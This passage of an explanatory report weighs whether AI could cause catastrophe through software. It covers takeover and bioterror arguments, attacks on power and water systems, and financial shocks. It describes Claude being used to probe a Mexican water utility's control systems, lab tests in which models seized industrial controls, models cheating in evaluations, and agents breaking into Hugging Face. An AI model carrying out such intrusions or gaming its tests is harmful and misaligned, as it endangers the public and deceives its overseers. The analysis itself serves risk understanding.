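He acknowledged that engineers might one day build something more autonomous, and they did so within three years. His point about robots is now the most outdated, because language models can produce the commands that robots carry out. His point about nuclear missiles still depends on governments acting sensibly.

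In his 2026 post, Smith maintains that he was right about the chatbots of early 2023. His mistake was to treat the chatbot, which is only one way of using a language model, as the whole technology. Computer code is also a language, and he thinks it is easier to learn because a program can be tested. A model that writes and runs its own programs can do much more than give a person bad advice. Smith says his fear of a catastrophe has grown.

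He still thinks robot armies are a long way off. An AI that wanted to dispense with people would have to control mining and refining, chipmaking, data centre construction and robot manufacturing. He writes that robotics is still fairly rudimentary, so AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world for years, and that it also lacks abilities such as a long memory. He adds that an AI capable of running all this would probably prefer peaceful coexistence, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This is his weakest reason, because it extends a pattern seen in humans to systems that may have quite different motives.

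A newer worry is that AI could cause hunger by disabling farm machinery. Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write that software before long. A malicious update could then stop the machines when few people remember how to repair the code. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it than those who learned it without AI. He thinks the whole human population would begin to starve within weeks. That seems too strong, because farmers who work without such machinery would go on growing food, but the result could easily be a catastrophe. Smith does not rank this risk first, because competing companies make AI and people could probably use one system to repair what another had broken.

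He worries most about bioterrorism. He imagines a near future in which robots do most laboratory work on viruses. A terrorist removes the safeguards from an advanced AI and has it write programs that design dangerous viruses and take over the laboratories that could make them. Unlike Karnofsky, he does not have to assume that AIs would turn on humanity, because the malice comes from a person. Asked whether the plan is possible, he answers "I don't know." He is not a biologist, and he cites GPT-5.2's answer that AI speeds up such work but does not yet remove the need for experiments. It is well established that laboratories are becoming more automated, but it is conjecture that they will become so automated, and so badly protected, that one person could use them in this way. A later section covers the evidence from biology.

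### Whether a superintelligence might be weak

The main objection to this whole line of argument also rests on the need for experiments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was the lead writer of its AI Action Plan, makes it in his 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *2023*. He strongly suspects that people will build machines smarter than themselves within a decade. He says he would support banning AI development if he believed that an AI could master the technology in Yudkowsky's story overnight, but he thinks intelligence doesn't work that way.

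Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and he separates it from knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball, he writes, but Ball would do better in a biology exam. A child with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece would not invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles.

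Ball also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn exactly how some processes turn out is to let them run. His example is a dry planet with mountains that is about to get an atmosphere and rain. He argues that no intelligence could work out from a map precisely where every river and lake will be in 50 years. Cells and economies are complex systems too, which is why scientists run experiments and entrepreneurs start companies to see what works.

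Other knowledge exists but is out of reach. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has secrets that are illegal to publish. Its staff also have tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down, and no one employee has all of it. A takeover would also require capital and run into many procedures that humans oversee. Ball does not think any one of these obstacles is decisive, but he thinks that together they would defeat even a hostile superintelligence with no special safeguards around it. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he added that fitting AI into physical systems takes decades of replacing equipment and building infrastructure.

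Ball's planet example sets a higher standard than a takeover would need. Someone can dam a valley to make a lake without predicting the course of every river, and a thermostat can keep a room at 21 degrees without any prediction of who will open a window. An AI could also act, observe the result and adjust. Each correction takes time, however, and a failed attempt may alert people, so complexity is a good reason to expect delay, but not certain failure. Ball wants automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. These would shorten the delay for medical researchers, but also for a hostile AI that gained control of the laboratories.

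*What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that Ball has refuted the possibility of an AI that can do anything, but the danger requires only an AI that is better than humans. Ball mocks the idea that an AI could work out relativity from a film of a falling apple, but nobody needs to do that to make a biological weapon. A commenter on the post adds that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. This objection works against anyone who rules out extinction altogether, but Ball's essay calls it "highly unlikely", and the obstacles he lists could still lower the odds.

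The post also compares Ball with the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson held that innovation is spread across too many people and firms for a single AI to get far ahead of the rest. According to the post, this argument concerns how fast AI would pull ahead and how many systems would share the lead, and it doesn't settle whether AI could eventually destroy humanity. But speed is a large part of the two sides' disagreement about the next ten years.

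A commenter on Ball's essay points out that humans build the very complicated machines that print computer chips. An AI that could do every economically useful task could build them too, without any of the powers that Ball finds implausible. The commenter accepts that takeover or extinction seems unlikely if AI cannot do all those tasks, largely because it could not sustain itself.

These replies are persuasive about intelligence but much less so about digital access. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical future with a billion robots, in which AI runs the armed forces, laboratories and critical infrastructure. That scenario assumes people have already given AI many bodies. Whether that could happen by 2036 depends on how fast factories can build robots and how readily institutions hand over control, and neither depends on intelligence alone.

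Ball directs his objection only at stories in which AI wipes out or enslaves humanity. He expects malicious use of AI to cause many kinds of harm in the coming years, some of which "might very well be catastrophic". A criminal who wants to cause a blackout can use techniques that other attackers have already developed, on equipment that already takes commands from a network.

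## Whether software can damage power, water and other infrastructure

Attackers used computers to break machinery and cut off electricity years before language models could use tools. In most of those cases, people restored service within hours or days.

### Damage before AI agents

Researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in 2010. It had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010. The plant continued to enrich uranium. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made the worm, and its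 makers knew that particular plant in great detail.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to US investigators. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. But the companies' control systems were still not working normally two months later.

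A year later, a program that automatically sent commands to circuit breakers cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. Staff again restored the supply by hand. An analyst at the industrial security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from electrical faults, so that engineers would damage the equipment when they reconnected the power. This attempt failed, apparently because of mistakes in the code.

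Both blackouts were serious but far short of catastrophic. In 2015, at most 225,000 customers lost power for 6 hours, a total of 1.35 million customer-hours. A two-week blackout for 10 million customers, which could stop water, heating and hospitals across a region, would total 3.36 billion customer-hours. That is about 2,500 times as much, with 44 times as many customers losing power for 56 times as long. The duration is probably harder to achieve, because staff can restore power by closing the breakers that an attacker opened. To keep the power off for weeks, an attacker would have to destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take years to replace, or keep retaking control faster than staff could regain it.

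In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system is a separate set of controllers that stops the plant when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. According to a later US indictment, the attackers' software, Triton, set off two automatic emergency shutdowns. The plant restarted after each one, and nobody was hurt. Of all these cases, Triton came closest to killing people, because an attacker who can switch off the safety system can let a dangerous fault continue until the plant explodes or leaks toxic gas.

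The widest disruption happened by accident, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Nearly all were working again within ten days. Causing this disruption required no knowledge of how airports or hospitals work, because so many organisations took automatic updates from the same supplier. Noah Smith fears that a malicious update to farm machinery could exploit the same weakness.

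### Attacks on small sites in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, compares the sabotage to arson because its only aim was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that let the grid operator control each site remotely, but the sites kept producing electricity. The attackers had been inside the heat plant's network for a long time, but security software blocked the data-wiping program they launched there.

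The attackers caused more disruption at a second heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that they stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and homes stayed warm. Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the attackers had got in through a private mobile network, which companies use to keep equipment off the public internet. A faulty setting had let any device on that network contact any other, and CERT Polska found that the same setting is common in Poland. CERT Polska blames a group that analysts connect to Russia's security service, the FSB, but the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

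The intruders who attacked American water utilities in late July 2026 used much simpler methods. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*, reports that they broke into programmable logic controllers that the utilities had left open to the internet. These small industrial computers run pumps and valves. The intruders targeted about 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. According to a state memo, they probably wanted to contaminate the supply by lowering the water pressure. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives the national count.

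Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders locked operators out by changing passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and some had flooding. Some had to run equipment by hand for long periods and tell residents to boil their water, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. One Minnesota treatment plant was offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. By the end of July nobody had reported any contamination.

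In the same month, an attack shut down a British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that it had no noticeable effect on the national supply. A government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* calls the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Officials suspect Iran of the American attacks, and press reports blame Iranian hackers for the British one. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

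### Why breaking in is easier than breaking equipment

An attacker who controls a company's office computers may still have trouble reaching its industrial equipment, because many operators keep that equipment on a separate network with few links to the office and none to the internet. This separation can fail, as it did at the second Polish heat plant, and it is becoming harder to maintain. Martin Serror, whose team at a German research institute built a training simulator for grid operators, says in pv magazine's *New simulation platform lets energy operators train against realistic cyberattacks* (2026) that conventional power plants are easier to isolate from communication networks than wind, solar and battery sites, which depend more on digital coordination. New sites of this kind therefore give attackers more targets, though most are small.

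The attacker also needs to understand the industrial process. Being able to open valves is of little use without knowing which one matters or how long it must stay open to cause harm before an alarm goes off. In Kyiv in 2016, the attackers knew enough to cause a blackout, but they failed at the more complicated job of damaging equipment.

Protection that works without the main computers may stop even a well-informed attacker. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens at a certain pressure regardless of any commands sent over the network. Protection that runs on software is weaker if attackers can reach it. According to Mondaq, CISA has warned of attacks in which intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions without the operators' knowledge.

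People can also run much of the equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the harm to each water utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes an international exercise in Tallinn in which military teams practise keeping infrastructure running while an attacker is inside the system. But manual operation needs staff who know how to do it, and a small utility can't send somebody to every pumping station at once.

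AI could weaken the first two of these barriers most, because getting through a network and learning how a plant works both depend on information. It can do much less against physical safeguards, such as a spring or a person turning a handwheel.

### Claude at a Mexican water utility

In January 2026 an unknown attacker used AI inside the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico. The attacker had also broken into several Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos studied more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data it collected. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept improving it as parts failed.

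The attacker had asked Claude to survey the office network and had not told it to look for control systems. Claude came across a server that linked the office to the industrial equipment, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

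The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment and had no earlier plan to attack any. Claude supplied the knowledge and suggested the target within hours of gaining access. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, concludes in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI is making such attacks possible for more people. Anthropic forbids this use of Claude, so its safeguards evidently failed. But a password stopped the attack, and recognising a link to a pumping station takes much less skill than damaging the station.

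### Tests in simulations and laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulation called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 no model could finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary office computing, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck on the same kind of step, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

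Going from no successes to three in ten may take only a modest improvement. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step, its chance of completing all seven is p⁷:

- p = 0.70 gives 8 per cent
- p = 0.84 gives 30 per cent
- p = 0.95 gives 70 per cent

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a long attack can seem out of reach until shortly before it becomes routine. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent would fit the result.

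AISI's simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts inside a small network with no active defenders, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. At a real plant, a failed first attempt might alert the staff and make later attempts fail. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber skills, which is another reason to be cautious about the scores.

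In the summer of 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to reconstruct an attack on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Researchers reconstruct attacks to find which parts their alarms miss, then rerun them after improving the defences. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 cut this work from several weeks to three hours. When one of its tools failed, Claude switched to another known technique. But the laboratory's experts had built the tools and chosen the task, so the test is better evidence that AI can speed up experts than that it can replace them.

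The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a more demanding test in October 2026. It built an isolated copy of a factory network in Virginia, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm gave two unnamed leading models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no technical documents. The models achieved all eight goals the firm set. In one run, a model reached the industrial controls from the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

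One model worked out that it could send commands to controllers while making the operators' screens show false readings, much as Stuxnet had done. Firewalls and other security software slowed the models or flagged their activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way, Help Net Security reports.

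This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real equipment moved, but it does not show that AI could wreck a power station. The models had to wait for human approval before any physical action, the movements were controlled, and Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary. The firm also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when customers are worried.

Another security company, Frenos, tested only whether models could plan attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three of ten models produced workable plans in about nine out of ten attempts. The same three models had full success rates of only 18 to 32 per cent, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. Some plans left out essential steps or relied on access the attacker would not have had. Even a failed attack can stop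 a service, however, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected network traffic.

### Whether known methods are enough

Dragos concludes that current AI models bring no new capabilities for attacking industrial systems, and that the attackers it has observed are not yet using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The tests are consistent with this. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models relied mostly on default passwords and on commands the devices were built to accept. Using AI changed how much time and how many specialists the attacks needed.

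That change could matter a great deal, because the intruders who caused floods at American water utilities didn't need new methods either. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that small operators with weak defences may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, but that this will probably change as AI does more of the work. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies support.

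If attacks became easier to carry out, the damage could also last longer, because many sites might need repair at once. Suppose a region has 20 repair crews, and each can restore two water systems a day. They could restore 30 systems in less than a day, but 3,000 would take them 75 days. The FBI and EPA noticed that contractors had set up similar networks for several of the utilities, so a method that worked at one could work at others. Attacks on that scale could plausibly cause a catastrophe without any new invention or destroyed transformers, but they would have to spread faster than warnings. In July, within days of the first attacks, federal agencies told utilities to disconnect exposed controllers, and each utility that did so left attackers with one fewer target.

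Dragos's argument is stronger for deliberate destruction. No public test has shown an AI working out how to break a large machine despite its independent protection, and needing this kind of knowledge made Stuxnet so difficult to build. A model might learn some of it from manuals and engineering textbooks, but details of a particular plant are often unpublished, and an attacker usually can't rehearse on a copy of the plant.

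Dragos based its conclusion partly on an intrusion that ended in February 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. That month, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its previous estimate. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster one. These tasks cover only part of what a real attack involves, and few concern industrial equipment, so the growth rate can't be applied directly to attacks on power stations.

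Attackers may soon be able to run such models without any company watching. AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that another downloadable model, Kimi K3, can attack small, weakly defended office networks on its own once given access. Downloadable models may lag further behind in attacking industrial systems, since the best one in Frenos's test produced a workable plan in only 36 per cent of attempts. An attack can also begin without a malicious person. In July 2026, according to METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

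### Using AI for defence

Defenders can use the same abilities, as they did with earlier tools for finding flaws. A model can also read thousands of alerts and pick out the few that matter. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes testing whether models could find faulty settings in the institute's own systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, covers trials of leading models for defending public bodies. Dragos is using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own products, which monitor industrial networks.

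Dragos has access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected defenders access. The first round went mainly to large technology and finance companies, and suppliers of industrial technology complained that they had been left out, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). Leaving them out of the first round was bad for infrastructure, because the defenders' head start may be short.

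Flaws found in old industrial controllers often go unfixed because manufacturers no longer issue fixes for many of these devices. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to replace or isolate them. Most of the agencies' other advice doesn't require AI, such as taking controllers off the public internet, setting strong passwords and practising manual operation. They also recommend turning a controller's physical key switch to the position that blocks changes to its program. Somebody has to visit each site to do this, but software cannot turn the key back, so an attacker's lack of a body does protect the controller in this case.

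Operators are starting to bring AI into their control rooms. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that the US Department of Energy has opened a facility where utilities can check whether a model behaves unsafely or is easy to manipulate before they rely on it. An AI system that runs equipment with the owner's permission does not have to break in, and may already have the password and the plant's manuals. If it makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it, the remaining protections are independent safety equipment and staff who notice in time.

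## Whether AI can cause financial harm through software alone

Financial harm can occur without any physical step, because most money is a set of database entries. The Bank of England calculated in 2014 that bank deposits made up 97 per cent of the money in circulation in Britain. If a thief or a faulty program changes an entry, the owner has already lost the money. By contrast, an attacker who gets into a waterworks must still make a pump or valve do something harmful. Finance is therefore the hardest case for the view that AI can do little harm without a body. How bad a loss is depends on whether somebody can reverse the change, and on what happens before they do.

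### Three sudden losses

Three market shocks from before the age of language models show how quickly this can happen.

On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its pace by trading volume and ignored price and time:

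contracts to sell each minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, so the program sold faster. For example, if this trading raises volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's sales rise from 1,800 a minute to 9,000.

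The fall spread from futures to shares. In about 20 minutes it erased $862 billion from the value of American companies, according to Bloomberg data in ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling for several more minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Some shares had briefly traded at a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Navinder Sarao, who had placed large fake orders that day from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to US charges, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

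Knight Capital, a firm that carried out share orders for brokers, suffered a more lasting loss on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had installed new code incorrectly and set off a defective old function, which could not recognise when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Staff at first made matters worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked, and the trading ended only when they shut the system down. Knight lost more than $460 million. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival.

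In the third shock, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account at 1.07 pm on 23 April 2013 to post one sentence falsely reporting explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. Shares fell within three minutes, briefly wiping $136.5 billion off the S&P 500 index, according to Reuters data in the Daily Maverick. Some traders blamed automatic trading. The Associated Press announced at 1.12 that the report was false, and the White House also denied it. KQED reported that the market recovered as quickly as it had fallen.

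Software or a false message caused each of these losses without physically damaging anything. The two largest falls mostly reversed within the hour. The smallest loss did the most lasting harm, because Knight owned the shares it had bought by mistake.

### How AI could make markets less stable

Economists worry most about many firms relying on similar AI models. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that such models could calm markets in ordinary times but make crises faster and more violent. When prices start to fall, each firm must decide whether to hold or sell. If all hold, the decline may stop, but if others are going to sell, the first to sell loses least. Models trained on similar data could make the same choice at the same moment. The argument is an inference, since no crisis has yet begun this way.

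In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji let trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. In some markets, they kept this up by trading aggressively when another program seemed to do so. In others, they had given up on aggressive strategies after a few bad results. Such collusion takes money from other investors and makes prices less informative. The experiment shows that separate programs can fall into a common pattern that nobody designed, though not that they can cause a crash.

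*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports a Federal Reserve experiment in which language models played a trading game that researchers had earlier run with people. The models relied more on their own information and copied the crowd less than the human traders had. This weakens the simplest fear of herding, but the game tested only imitation, and two firms using the same model could sell at the same time without either copying the other.

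The speed of AI trading is a separate problem. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in 2024 that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas ordinary actively managed funds took more than a year. Some traded even more during the panic of March 2020, but the funds were small, and the IMF described herd-like selling only as a possibility. The flash crash is better evidence that automatic selling can happen faster than buyers can absorb it. The program that drove the crash followed one crude rule, whereas an AI might detect that its own sales were lowering the price and stop. It might also learn to profit from the fall, and the Bank of England warned in 2025 that trading models could learn to make market stress more likely.

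Bank runs have already become faster without AI. Customers of Washington Mutual, an American bank, withdrew about $17 billion over roughly ten days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day. Together, these sums made up most of its deposits. Rumours spread online, and customers could move money with a few taps on a phone. If households let AI agents move their savings to wherever seems safest, a run could start while the bank's managers are asleep. This is also an inference. In a 2025 British survey, about 60 per cent of customers shown AI-generated rumours about their bank said they would probably move money, but people don't always do what they say in surveys.

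Firms also depend on the same few suppliers. In a 2024 survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, three companies accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers named, and three for 44 per cent of the model providers. A faulty CrowdStrike update that year showed that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many firms. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the central bank drew the same lesson from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. None of these outages caused a financial crisis.

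The size of these risks depends on how much firms let AI decide. In the 2024 British survey, AI made decisions entirely on its own in only 2 per cent of uses. By June 2026, 52 per cent of financial respondents to a Cambridge survey were using AI agents in some form, but more than half of those were only running pilots, according to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

### Fraud by imitation

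Criminals already use AI to commit fraud. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

An experiment suggests that criminals could use AI to do the groundwork for fraud at little cost. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers emails containing a link. Personalised emails written by AI got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. Someone who clicks on a link may still not send money, but a model can write such emails by the million.

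The total loss is hard to measure because victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime in 2024. Even a large rise would hurt many people without threatening the financial system, because the losses are spread across thousands of separate cases and most of the money passes to someone else. A forgery aimed at the whole market could do more damage. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, pushed the S&P 500 down by about 0.3 per cent before officials denied there had been an explosion. The fall was smaller than the one after the Associated Press hoax, perhaps because the image didn't come from a trusted account.

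### How banks and regulators responded to Mythos

Most official concern in 2026 was about hacking. On 7 April the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleanor Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that one fear was an outage in the systems banks use to send each other money.

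JPMorgan Chase had early access to Anthropic's Mythos AI through Project Glasswing and could use it to look for flaws in its own systems. The Federal Reserve, which had warned about Mythos, went without access for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told British firms that the best models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and at lower cost. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was more guarded in July in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026). He gave Parliament's Treasury Committee the usual caution about simulated attacks, and added that the models were expensive to run at scale and that only trusted partners could use the most powerful ones. The restriction on access was never likely to hold for long, because downloadable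 models are only months behind. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, suggested a lag of four to eight months. If that is right, criminals could have had an equivalent of April's Mythos Preview between August and December.

Bailey also pointed out that repairing software flaws could cause trouble even without an attack. By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which many banks rely on. If one update in a thousand caused an outage, a bank that installed 100 updates a month would have an outage about every ten months on average, and a bank that installed 1,000 would have about one a month. Bailey wrote that the Bank was considering whether critical firms should be able to rebuild their systems from bare machines or switch to a stand-in system that provides a minimum service.

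In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the G20 countries, proposed that firms running their own AI agents should have people approve high-risk actions, such as payments above a set size. Knight's case shows a weakness in that rule, because its 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each and a limit on single trades might have caught none of them. A limit on the total would have stopped the system within minutes. teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said the same month that having a human check every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic.

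By August the FSB, which Bailey also chairs, was calling AI's effect on hacking the most immediate concern for global finance. It asked firms to prepare for several institutions failing at once, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reports that new British guidance in November advised banks and insurers to make their boards responsible for the risk.

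Encryption then became a worry too, because banks use it to check that payment instructions are genuine, and a thief who could break it might forge them. Katharine Braddick, who heads the Bank of England's supervisory arm, told Parliament on 1 December that regulators had expected this danger to come from quantum computers but now saw it coming from AI. Seers reports in *UK watchdog urges banks to prepare for AI-driven cryptography risks* that rumours of an AI company cracking a widely used encryption method appear to be unfounded. American and British officials see no immediate and widespread threat.

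### What people can undo

People who doubt that AI could cause a financial disaster can point to many market safeguards. In *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blogger who reposted the official findings on the May 2010 flash crash asked what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to cause another. Regulators had already begun to address this risk in June 2010, when they approved a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). They have since replaced that halt with price bands that block extreme trades. Trading across the whole American market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, as happened four times in March 2020.

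A trading halt works well against a mistake or a false rumour because it gives people time to find out that nothing is wrong. In March 2020 the bad news was true, and shares kept falling after the halts. They recovered after the Federal Reserve and Congress provided enormous support.

Central banks can also lend to a bank that is sound but short of cash. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government protected all its depositors and the Federal Reserve opened a new lending scheme within a weekend. Capital rules make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. But Martin Moloney, a senior FSB official, said in December that making banks hold more capital was not necessarily the right way to protect them from cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks,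 official warn*. Neither emergency lending nor extra capital restores a corrupted database, so backups are more useful, provided the attacker has not secretly altered them too.

Banks and courts can reverse many thefts. In 2016 hackers sent orders to move almost $1 billion out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. Banks blocked most of the orders and recovered $20 million from Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it vanished through casinos. The thieves needed human helpers to turn the stolen bank balances into untraceable cash, and needing such help slows down anyone who steals from a bank.

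Cryptocurrency removes much of that protection. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and no authority could reverse the transfers. In early December 2026, after the US National Security Agency warned that AI had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption, bitcoin fell from above $59,000 to $48,260 in two days. Nobody had stolen any bitcoin by breaking its encryption, but the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026) explains that victims of such a theft would have no bank to turn to. Trading platforms worsened the fall by automatically closing more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low*.

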